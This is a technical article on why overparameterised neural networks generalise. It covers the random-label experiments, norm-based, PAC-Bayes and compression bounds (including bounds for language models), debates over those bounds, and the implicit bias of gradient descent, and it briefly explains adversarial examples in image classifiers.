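# Why overparameterised neural networks generalise, and how the answer bears on adversarial examples

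## What generalisation is, and why networks that can memorise pose a puzzle

Generalisation is a model's ability to predict well on data it was not trained on. An image classifier trained on 50,000 labelled photographs of dogs, ships and frogs is useful only if it also labels new photographs correctly. According to a long-standing account in statistics, a model generalises when it is not flexible enough to fit its training data by accident. Deep neural networks do not match that account. Many have enough adjustable parameters to fit any labels, even random ones, yet after training on real labels they usually predict new cases well. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, but none is generally accepted.

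Despite their accuracy, the same networks can make mistakes when an image is altered by a deliberately chosen change too small for a person to notice. Whether one account can explain both their accuracy and these mistakes is an open question.

### Error, training and the gap

A neural network for classification takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic, and returns a score for each possible label. The network predicts the label with the highest score. Its architecture fixes the number of layers and the connections between them, while training sets the weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs. Each setting of the weights gives one function from inputs to labels, and the set of all functions an architecture can compute is its hypothesis class.

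The theory assumes that training examples and future examples are drawn independently from the same fixed but unknown probability distribution over inputs and labels. Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among held-out examples from the same distribution, and it estimates the error on new data. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error. A small gap does not make a good classifier, since one that guesses at random does equally badly on training data and new data, so its gap is near zero. A lookup table that stores the training examples makes no errors on them but can only guess at anything else, so its gap is large.

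Training usually proceeds by gradient descent. The error rate changes in jumps, so trainers replace it with a smooth loss, which is small when the correct label gets a high score. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the weights a little the opposite way: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation than using the full set. A network that ends up fitting every training example exactly, including mislabelled ones, interpolates the data. An overparameterised network has enough weights to do so whatever the labels are. Many weight settings then fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on new inputs.

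Theorists often compare such settings by weight norm and by margin. The weight norm is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The margin of an example is how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. Its value depends on where it is measured. The output margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest rival score, and the input margin is the size of the smallest change to the input that moves the example across the boundary. Doubling every parameter in the last layer doubles all the output margins without changing any prediction, so an output margin means little unless it is compared with the size of the weights.

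### The classical guarantee

If a classifier is chosen before anyone sees the data, its training error on n examples is an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes, like the share of heads in n coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds this average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). This bound does not carry over to a trained classifier, because the algorithm picks its function after looking at the data and may pick one that does well on those examples only by chance.

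The remedy, which the dissertation *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) sets out, is to ask that no function in the class be lucky. If the class H has |H| members, the chance that at least one of them has a gap of t or more is at most |H| · e^(−2nt²). Set this equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

gap ≤ √[ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ].

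A guarantee like this, which holds for all functions in a class at once, is called uniform convergence. The guarantee depends on the size of the class, |H|, only through its logarithm. Up to a change of units, ln|H| is the number of bits needed to single out one member of the class, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the "description cost".

Real networks meet the finiteness condition because computers store weights at finite precision, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) states. A network with 1.6 million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power 51.2 million possible weight settings, so ln|H| is about 35.5 million. With 50,000 training images, dividing by 2n = 100,000 gives 355, and the square root of that is about 19. (For a failure probability of 1%, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, which makes no visible difference.) Error cannot exceed 1, so a guarantee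 that the gap is at most 19 is useless, or "vacuous", as theorists call it. For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, ln|H| could be at most about 1,000. That corresponds to a description of about 1,400 bits, enough to store about 45 of the 1.6 million weights.

The VC dimension extends the argument to infinite classes by replacing ln|H| with the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. But *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) records that, for networks of a given depth, the VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in the class can fit random labels on the actual training inputs, so it can reflect limits on norm or margin as well as size.

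A vacuous bound does not mean that a network will generalise poorly. The classical theorems concern guarantees that hold for every possible data source, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a hypothesis class too rich for such a guarantee may still do well on particular sources. Another obvious way to rescue the classical account was to propose that SGD might only ever reach a small, well-behaved subset of the class, so that the bound should count only the hypotheses in that subset rather than all 2 to the power 51.2 million.

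### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image networks once on the original data and once on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. The images, the architecture, the optimiser and its settings stayed the same.

Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. They trained a small version of Inception on it, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters at every position in the image) with about 1.65 million weights. They also trained a variant without batch normalisation (rescaling each layer's outputs to steady training). The other networks were a small AlexNet, which is an older convolutional design, and two multilayer perceptrons, in which every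 unit connects to every unit of the next layer. They trained the full-size Inception V3 on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

They also trained the networks with and without the usual explicit regularisers. Weight decay penalises the squared weight norm, data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as random crops, and dropout sets the outputs of random units to zero during training. The table gives training accuracy, then test accuracy, in per cent. "Regularised" means cropping and weight decay for the small Inception and AlexNet, weight decay alone for the other CIFAR-10 networks, and all three regularisers for Inception V3.

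| Network | True labels, regularised | True labels, unregularised | Random labels, unregularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 / 89.05 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Small Inception, no batch normalisation | 100.0 / 83.00 | 100.0 / 82.00 | 100.0 / 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 99.90 / 81.22 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 100.0 / 53.35 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
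| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 99.80 / 50.39 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |
| Inception V3 (ImageNet) | 92.18 / 77.84 | 99.53 / 59.80 | 95.20 / 0.11 |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but scored at chance on the test set, because random labels contain nothing that helps predict the test labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer and needed no retuning. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. The networks therefore still learned from the signal that remained in a partly corrupted training set, and memorised the rest.

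In further runs they kept the true labels and altered the images. One version shuffled the pixels of every training and test image in the same random way. Another gave each image its own shuffle, and a third replaced the images with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. The networks fitted the training data in all three cases, and they started to converge sooner on individually shuffled images or noise than on random labels, perhaps because such inputs lie further apart than natural images of one class do. The paper gives no test accuracies for these inputs. Accuracy on pure noise could only be at chance level, but a figure for the shared shuffle would have been useful, because it keeps all the information in the image and destroys only the neighbourhood structure that convolutional networks exploit.

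Regularisation mattered less than textbooks suggested. Without it, the small Inception lost about 3 points of test accuracy. Most of that difference was due to cropping, since the network reached 89.31% with cropping alone and 86.03% with weight decay alone. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 18 points to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisers also did not reliably prevent memorisation. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay, and the small Inception and the perceptrons still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly with weight decay. Only AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when weight decay was used.

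Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to memorise any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. Their construction uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then sorts them by position. Each input gets its own hidden unit, with a threshold just below that input's position, so that the unit is active only for that input and the ones above it. One can then set the output weights in order, from the lowest input up, so that each corrects the error the earlier units leave on its input. For CIFAR-10 this comes to about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

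### What the experiment rules out

Without regularisation, the small Inception has a generalisation gap of 14 points when trained on true labels and 90 points when trained on random labels. A guarantee that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples gives the same bound on the gap for both runs. Because that bound must hold for the random-label run, it must be at least 90 points, which makes it useless for the true-label run.

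Explanations that look only at the algorithm have the same problem. For example, uniform stability measures how sensitive a training algorithm is to the replacement of a single example, in the worst case and regardless of the labels, so its value is also the same for both runs. Nor does it help to suppose that SGD searches only a small part of the hypothesis class. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that if SGD could reach only a simple set of functions, training on random labels would have produced high training error, because no function in a simple set fits those labels.

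The runs differ in how the labels relate to the images, so the explanation must involve something about the data. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, attribute the classical theory's problems to leaving this out. The theory allows any data source, however hard to learn from, whereas real images have a very particular statistical structure.

Gradient descent could therefore still play a large part, provided the explanation covers what it does with real labels that it does not do with random ones. A complexity measure computed from the trained weights also remains possible, since training on real labels and training on random ones end at different weights. But the data alone cannot explain generalisation. The three-layer perceptron and the small Inception both reach 100% training accuracy on the same true labels without regularisation, but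 the perceptron scores 52% on the test set and the Inception scores 86%.

The effect of network size is also hard to explain. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* reports that 32 hidden units are enough for zero training error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and that test error keeps falling as the network grows beyond that size. If the number of weights were the relevant measure of complexity, test error should rise instead.

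Some researchers think the mystery is overblown. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that works with a probability distribution over functions, also perfectly fits CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and still predicts reasonably well. He adds that long-standing bounds that weight each function by its prior plausibility, instead of counting all functions equally, need not be vacuous. He is right that the behaviour is not unique to deep networks, but this means that more models need explaining. We also still need to explain why training on real data finds functions for which these bounds are favourable.

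### Errors next to almost every input

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that the network misclassifies it, although its true label stays the same. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered such inputs in image networks and named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their method holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image, the reverse of training. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network assign that label to x + r while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label.

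The search succeeded on every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels in a 256-level image. The digit experiments show that the direction of a change affects the error rate far more than its size does. A small perceptron trained on half of the MNIST training set misread 2% of the test digits. Deliberately chosen changes of average size 0.06 made it misread all of them, while random noise of the same size left its error at 2.2%. In another test, noise with a standard deviation of 1, strong enough to make the digits hardly readable to a person, still left accuracy at 51%.

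These errors partly carried over to other networks, so they were not just a quirk of one overfitted network. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes to 0.1, the altered digits also fooled a network trained on the other half of the data 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for noise of equal size. Linear classifiers have the same weakness, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) emphasises, so depth is not the cause.

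Researchers measure this failure with robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size ε. At ε = 0, it equals ordinary test accuracy. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice researchers estimate robust accuracy with strong attacks. The estimate can be too high but not too low, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist.

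The second half of the puzzle is that a network can have low average error and still make errors very close to almost every input. Nearly all test images lie on the correct side of the decision boundary, but only a tiny distance from it. This is possible because test error is an average over the data source, so inputs that the source almost never produces barely affect it. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs might resemble the rational numbers, which are vanishingly improbable yet close to every point. Later accounts appeal to fragile features and to geometry.

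### Five explanations of generalisation

One view is that training finds functions with short descriptions, so a classical bound becomes informative when it counts only the bits needed to describe the function found. Another, a working hypothesis in the review *Deep learning* (2021), is that networks generalise because the training algorithm tends to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. A third view, from work on benign overfitting, is that fitting noisy labels can be harmless in high dimensions because the model can absorb the noise with little effect on its predictions elsewhere. According to the volume hypothesis, the optimiser hardly matters because the weight settings that fit the data and generalise take up far more volume than those that fit the data but don't generalise. A fifth view is that networks generalise because training builds internal features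 that capture the structure of real data.

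## The view that trained networks are simple enough for classical theory

Some theorists think the classical theory needs only a complexity measure computed from the trained weights, a possibility the random-label experiment leaves open. They think a network with millions of weights can still compute a simple function, and that counting weights was the wrong way to measure simplicity.

### The size of the weights

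*The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998) gave an early version of this idea. Earlier results suggested that the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. Bartlett proved that if training finds small weights with a small squared error on the training set, performance on new data depends on the size of the weights rather than their number.

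A conference paper by Bartlett (1996) gives the rate. Suppose a network has l layers of sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly between two fixed levels, and the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A. Up to logarithmic factors, the error on new data then exceeds an estimate made on the training set by at most

(cA)^(l(l+1)/2) · √(ln d / n),

where n is the number of examples, d the input dimension and c a constant. The number of units does not appear, so the network can be as wide as one likes if each unit's weights keep the same total. Depth is expensive, however: the exponent is 3 for two layers and 15 for five.

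Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, brought the idea to modern networks. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) writes out their bound factor by factor. Without logarithms, and with a slightly simpler first term, it is

test error ≤ (share of training examples with output margin below γ) + B/(γ√n) · ∏‖Wᵢ‖₂ · [Σ(‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁/‖Wᵢ‖₂)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

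B is the length of the longest input. Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, and its spectral norm ‖Wᵢ‖₂ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any vector. The product of these norms therefore limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. The last factor uses the ratio of each matrix's summed column lengths, ‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁, to its spectral norm. This ratio is 1 if only one column is non-zero, and it grows as the weight is spread over more columns. The threshold γ can take any positive value. A larger γ shrinks the second term but leaves more training examples below the threshold.

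Dividing by the margin while multiplying by the norms makes the bound indifferent to scale, so doubling the last layer's weights leaves it unchanged.

The measure also distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of label, compared the normalised margins, and found that the random labels were much harder to fit. During training, the normalised margins stabilised even though the weights kept growing. Weight decay had little effect on the margins or on generalisation, in line with what Zhang and colleagues found.

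The numerical value of such a bound, though, is usually far too large. A ten-layer network whose layers can each double the length of a vector has a norm product of 1,024, and because the bound shrinks only with the square root of n, cancelling that factor takes about a million times as many examples. The network stretches an input by the full product only if each layer's output points in the direction the next layer stretches most, and real inputs need not meet this condition. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, evaluated the leading norm-based Rademacher bounds on networks trained by SGD and found them vacuous.

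### A prior over weights

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) derives a spectral margin bound by another route, from how much the network's output moves when its weights change slightly. That route, PAC-Bayes, gave the first useful numbers. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

The finite-class bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among all functions. The division can instead be unequal. Before seeing the data, give each function h a prior probability P(h), and allow it a failure probability of δ · P(h). The total is still at most δ, and Hoeffding's inequality now gives, for every h at once,

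gap ≤ √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ].

If every function has equal prior probability, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H| and the bound reduces to the earlier one. An unequal prior gives tighter bounds for functions with probability above 1/|H| and looser bounds for those below it. The bound holds even if the prior is wrong, though a bad choice makes it looser. But the prior must not depend on the training data, or one could put all the probability on whatever function training found.

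PAC-Bayes bounds extend this from single functions to distributions. After training, one chooses a posterior Q, a distribution over weight settings that may depend on the data in any way, and makes each prediction with weights drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over draws from Q. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on settings that P made improbable. In the version that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, attribute to McAllester, with probability at least 1 − δ,

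average error of Q on new data ≤ average training error of Q + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ].

For normal distributions one can read off what each weight costs. If P gives a weight mean w₀ and standard deviation σ, and Q gives it mean w and standard deviation s, the weight adds

ln(σ/s) + [s² + (w − w₀)²]/(2σ²) − ½

to the divergence. A weight that Q leaves exactly as P had it costs nothing. The cost rises with the distance training moves the weight and with the precision it needs. Fixing a weight at w₀ to within 1% of σ costs about 4.1, and doing so for all 1.6 million weights of the small Inception would allow a gap of about 8 on CIFAR-10. So the bound is useful only if most weights tolerate large random changes without much harm to the training error. Theorists call this property flatness, because the training loss then curves upward only gently around the solution.

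Dziugaite and Roy looked for such a region around the weights that SGD had found. From there, they ran SGD again to tighten the bound, adjusting the mean and standard deviation of every weight to reduce the sum of the perturbed network's training loss and the KL term. On a two-class version of MNIST, the resulting upper bound on the error was 16% to 22%, depending on the architecture. Held-out data gave a bound of about 3%, so theirs was at least five times too high. A VC bound on MNIST is already vacuous for a network with 72 hidden units in its first layer.

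### Short descriptions

A prior can also favour functions with short descriptions. Let P(h) be proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Then ln(1/P(h)) is at most K · ln 2. Nobody can compute K, but it is at most the size of any file from which a fixed program can rebuild the network, plus a small allowance for marking where the file ends. To get a guarantee, one compresses the network, measures the compressed version's training error and file size, and puts both into the bound.

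*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reports the first such guarantees for networks of practical size. Lotfi and colleagues later compressed networks much further. They wrote the full weight vector as θ = θ₀ + Rv, where θ₀ is the random starting point, R is a fixed random matrix and v is a much shorter vector, and they trained only v. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and R, so the compressed file only needs to store v. They also rounded each entry of v to one of a few values, learned during training, and gave the most common values the shortest codes.

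Their best MNIST network takes up 0.38 kilobytes, about 3,000 bits, compared with 6.23 kilobytes for the 2018 method. For a network of that size and 60,000 training images, the simple formula limits the gap between training and test error to about 13 percentage points. A sharper form of the theorem guarantees a total error of at most 11.6%.

The table gives guaranteed errors in per cent. The first entry in the last column is the held-out bound. The others in that column are test errors of different networks described earlier (Szegedy and colleagues' digit perceptron and Zhang and colleagues' regularised Inceptions), so they only indicate what ordinary training achieves.

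| Dataset and source | Prior fixed before any data | Prior trained on part of the data | Guessing | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy | 16–22 | – | 50 | about 3 |
| MNIST, Lotfi and colleagues | 11.6 | 1.4 | 90 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues | 58.2 | 16.6 | 90 | 11 |
| ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues | 93.5 | 40.9 | 99.9 | 22 |

The bounds in the third column are much tighter but explain much less about generalisation. Lotfi and colleagues obtained them by training a network on one part of the data, centring the prior on that network, and computing the bound on the rest. They found that nearly all the learning then happens in the first stage, which the bound does not cover. The KL term falls almost to zero, leaving something close to an ordinary check on held-out data. They conclude that only bounds with a prior fixed in advance help explain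 generalisation, which for CIFAR-10 means the 58.2% bound rather than the 16.6% one.

Even so, the fixed-prior bounds vary with the data as an explanation should. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network and a perceptron, each with 500,000 weights. On normal CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network compresses better and gets a lower error bound. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way removes this advantage but doesn't affect the perceptron, which never relied on which pixels were neighbours. With shuffled labels, the error bound is 100% for both, because any network that fits the labels takes more bits to describe than the training data.

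### Language models

Language models pose two extra difficulties. Their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token (a word or word fragment), has no upper limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, also by Lotfi et al., caps the loss by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction. The tokens in a document also depend on one another, so they do not count as independent examples, and the paper treats whole documents as the examples instead. But a model may have hundreds of times more weights than there are training documents, so it needs extreme compression.

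Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, count tokens instead, as Lotfi's group had done in a second paper. They bound the average gap between the loss on each training token and the expected loss if one redrew that token with the preceding text held fixed. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, b the bits kept per weight and V the vocabulary size. The complexity is C ≈ (N/D) · b · ln 2, and

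gap ≤ C · ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss added by rounding the weights).

Here Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and √(2C) is the term added by capping the loss. In their worked example, V is 50,000, b is 3, and there are 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed amount of computation. The four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, and add up to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. The training loss corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and the guaranteed loss to choosing among about 45.

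They computed the bound for the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the Pile, the text collection used to train them. They left out the largest model because it did not round properly. The bound improves with model size, as the training loss does, but the two biggest terms in the gap do not shrink if b and N/D stay fixed.

This result has little bearing on overparameterised networks, though. Its complexity term is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by the number of tokens, which is classical counting. It works because these models have twenty tokens for every weight, whereas the small Inception had about thirty weights for every image.

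Finzi and colleagues also estimated the information in a model without counting its weights. In their argument, a sender transmits the training text to a receiver who has an identical untrained model. Both copies train on each token as it arrives, and the sender encodes the next token with the current model, so the receiver ends up with both the text and the trained model. The area between the loss curve during training and the final loss therefore estimates an upper limit on the information in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grows only as the square root of the number of weights. It gives worse bounds than rounding at the sizes they tested, but they expect it to give better ones for models of about 20 to 30 billion weights. They add that the argument shows that the model holds little information but does not explain why.

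A later attempt, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), replaces the number of weights with the number of active features in a learned dictionary, about 24,000 for GPT-2 Small and 16,000 for Gemma-2B. For GPT-2 Small, it guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For Gemma-2B, the corresponding figures are 13.60, 17.97 and 6.43. With a smaller calibration sample, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11, which is worse than guessing.

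Other recent work applies bounds to narrower stages of building a system. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concerns further training on answers that a program can check, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) the search for a good prompt. The bound for a prompt depends heavily on the prior. If every 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 is equally likely, ln(1/P(h)) is about 216, and 100 examples give a vacuous bound. A prior that favours plausible prompts can lower ln(1/P(h)).

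### Wilson's argument

Wilson, who co-wrote the 2022 compression paper and the language-model paper by Finzi and colleagues, uses these bounds to argue more generally that restricting the class of functions, the usual way to prevent overfitting, is unnecessary and often harmful. He recommends allowing any function that might describe the data and adding a "soft inductive bias", which favours some functions without ruling any out.

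His main illustration is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients, Σ 2ʲ·wⱼ², whose weight doubles with each power of x. Given points on a straight line, the model fits a line, since higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. On more complicated data, it uses more of the higher powers, and it can even fit pure noise exactly. Zhang and colleagues found this combination puzzling in neural networks, but nobody finds it mysterious in the polynomial.

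Wilson applies the same idea to double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises near the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. He tracks the effective dimensionality, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where the λᵢ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions and α is a constant. Each direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if the data firmly determine it and nearly 0 if they barely constrain it. In his examples, a residual network and a linear model, the effective dimensionality rises until the model can exactly fit the training data and then falls, along with the test error.

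The argument is weakest where it moves from the polynomial to the network. The polynomial's preference comes from an explicit penalty, whereas a network trained without regularisation has no such term. Wilson suggests that larger networks have relatively more flat, compressible solutions, but he acknowledges that research into how size produces this preference is at an early stage.

The evidence on size is also less favourable than he suggests. He cites Lotfi and colleagues (2022) among the works whose bounds can become tighter as networks grow. But they acknowledge as a limitation that their bounds favour models with fewer parameters, although larger ones tend to generalise better. So for image networks, compression bounds do not yet explain why test error keeps falling as a network grows past the size needed to fit its data.

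Wilson accepts that deep learning is special in some ways, especially in representation learning. Most older models combine fixed features of the input, while a network learns the features, and with them a measure of which inputs are alike. Two photographs of faces turned to the same angle can differ greatly pixel by pixel, yet a trained network can represent them as similar. Wilson also mentions that one type of network now works for text, images and tables, and that paths of almost constant low loss link the solutions of separate training runs, which is called mode connectivity. These differences limit what his main argument can explain. Gaussian processes also have a soft preference for simple functions, so that preference alone cannot account for the wide lead that deep networks took over other methods on ImageNet.

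### Which network the guarantee covers

Critics object that many of these bounds do not apply to the network that was actually trained. The spectral margin bound does, but it is vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy's guarantee covers a network that draws new random weights for each prediction, centred on means that a second round of optimisation has moved away from the trained weights. Lotfi and colleagues' bound covers a network trained in a small subspace, with rounded weights. The document-level bounds for language models require compression by a factor of more than 100, which, according to Finzi and colleagues, "cripples model performance". Finzi and colleagues' own bound covers the trained model after rounding and a little smoothing, and in their example the rounding raises the loss by only about 0.1 nats.

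The substitution reduces accuracy most on ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network there to 46.3 kilobytes and guaranteed an error of at most 94.1%. By the simple formula, a file of that size allows a gap of about 32 points between training and test error, so the compressed network must misclassify at least about 60% of its training images. The 2018 ImageNet paper had calculated that about 30 kilobytes would give a sharp bound, but for a network that classified 90% of its training images correctly.

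*Position* (2025) makes the same criticism. It reports that the compressed network's training error is large and largely determines the bound's value, so the bound may measure the quality of the compression scheme more than the original network's ability to generalise. It also finds that the KL term hardly changes as the training set grows, so the bound tightens with more data only because n is in the denominator, whatever the network learns from the extra examples.

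Wilson replies that networks trained in small subspaces often perform nearly as well as the originals, but the ImageNet figures show that this does not hold at the compression rates the bounds require. He also points out that the prior-weighted bound applies directly to a network with fixed weights. This is true but gains little, because without compression the guaranteed gap for the small Inception is again 19. He adds that the ability to compress a large network is informative in itself, and that the newest language-model bounds do not rely on such compression. The language-model point is stronger, although it depends on having more tokens than weights.

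Several papers try to bound the error of the original network. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) extends a compression argument to the full model, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) claims to need no substitute. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses surrogates that can be certified. The trained network can err only where the surrogate errs or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the sum of those two rates. This works if the surrogate is a close copy. But if a compressed network misclassifies 60% of the ImageNet training images and the original classifies nearly all of them correctly, the two disagree on most images and the sum exceeds 100%.

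## The view that gradient descent selects solutions that generalise

Compression bounds guarantee that a network generalises if training finds a function with a short description, but they do not explain why training finds one. Many theorists look for the reason in gradient descent, which tends to reach some solutions that fit the training data rather than others, even without an added penalty. They call this tendency implicit bias. To explain generalisation this way, they must identify the solutions that gradient descent reaches and show that those solutions predict well on new data, but most of the theorems only identify the solutions.

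### Linear regression from zero

The bias is easiest to derive for linear regression. The model predicts w·x, the sum of each weight times its input, and training minimises L(w) = ½Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². The gradient is Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, so every update adds some multiple of each training input to w. So if w starts at zero, it remains a linear combination of the training inputs.

Suppose training reaches a w that fits all the data, and let w′ be any other vector that does. Both give the same prediction on every training input, so (w′ − w)·xᵢ = 0 for each i. The difference w′ − w is perpendicular to all the training inputs, and so to w, which is a combination of them. By Pythagoras,

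‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖w′ − w‖²,

so w′ is longer than w. Gradient descent has found the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

A linear model with weights w = (w₁, w₂) fits the single training example x = (3, 1), y = 1 whenever 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent can only move along (3, 1), so w = c(3, 1). Fitting the label requires 10c = 1, which gives w = (0.3, 0.1). With a step size of 0.05, c takes the values 0.05, 0.075, 0.0875 and so on towards 0.1. The vector (0, 1) also fits, but its length is 1 rather than 0.32. The two solutions disagree on new inputs such as x = (0, 1), for which they predict 0.1 and 1 respectively.

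Gradient descent goes to the fitting solution nearest to its starting point, and if it started at (0, 1) it would not move at all. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that random batches make no difference. Neither does momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

A bias of this kind is compatible with the random-label experiment because the model can still fit difficult labels, though they may require a longer weight vector. For example, if the similar inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) both have the label 1, the minimum-norm solution is (1, 0), with length 1. If their labels are 1 and −1, it is (0, 10), with length 10. Labels that change abruptly between similar inputs need large weights, and Bartlett's bounds are worse for large weights. Whether the shortest solution predicts well depends on how the inputs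 are distributed.

### Margins in classification

Classifiers are usually trained on the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output margin, or on cross-entropy, which extends it to several classes. This loss is never exactly zero. If a linear classifier separates the two classes, lengthening its weight vector w always reduces the loss, so the weights grow without limit and there is no shortest minimiser. But predictions depend only on the direction of w. Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance from the nearest training examples is as large as possible.

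The reason is that an example with margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, the first contributes about 2.7 times as much as the second. Once the weight vector is ten times longer, the margins are 10 and 20, and the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. Eventually the examples nearest the boundary almost entirely determine the direction of the weight vector. It becomes a combination of those examples with no negative coefficients, which characterises the maximum-margin separator. Unlike in regression, the starting point has no effect on the final direction.

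However, convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. After t steps, the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the distance from that direction is typically proportional to 1/ln t, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why long training can help even when the training loss is already tiny. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% after 50 passes through the data to 8.9% after 4,000. The loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because longer weight vectors increase the loss on each image the network still misclassifies. The fall in error is only weak evidence for a margin effect, though, because the error had already reached 9.1% after 400 passes, while the network was still learning to fit its training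 set, and the next 3,600 passes lowered it by only 0.2 points.

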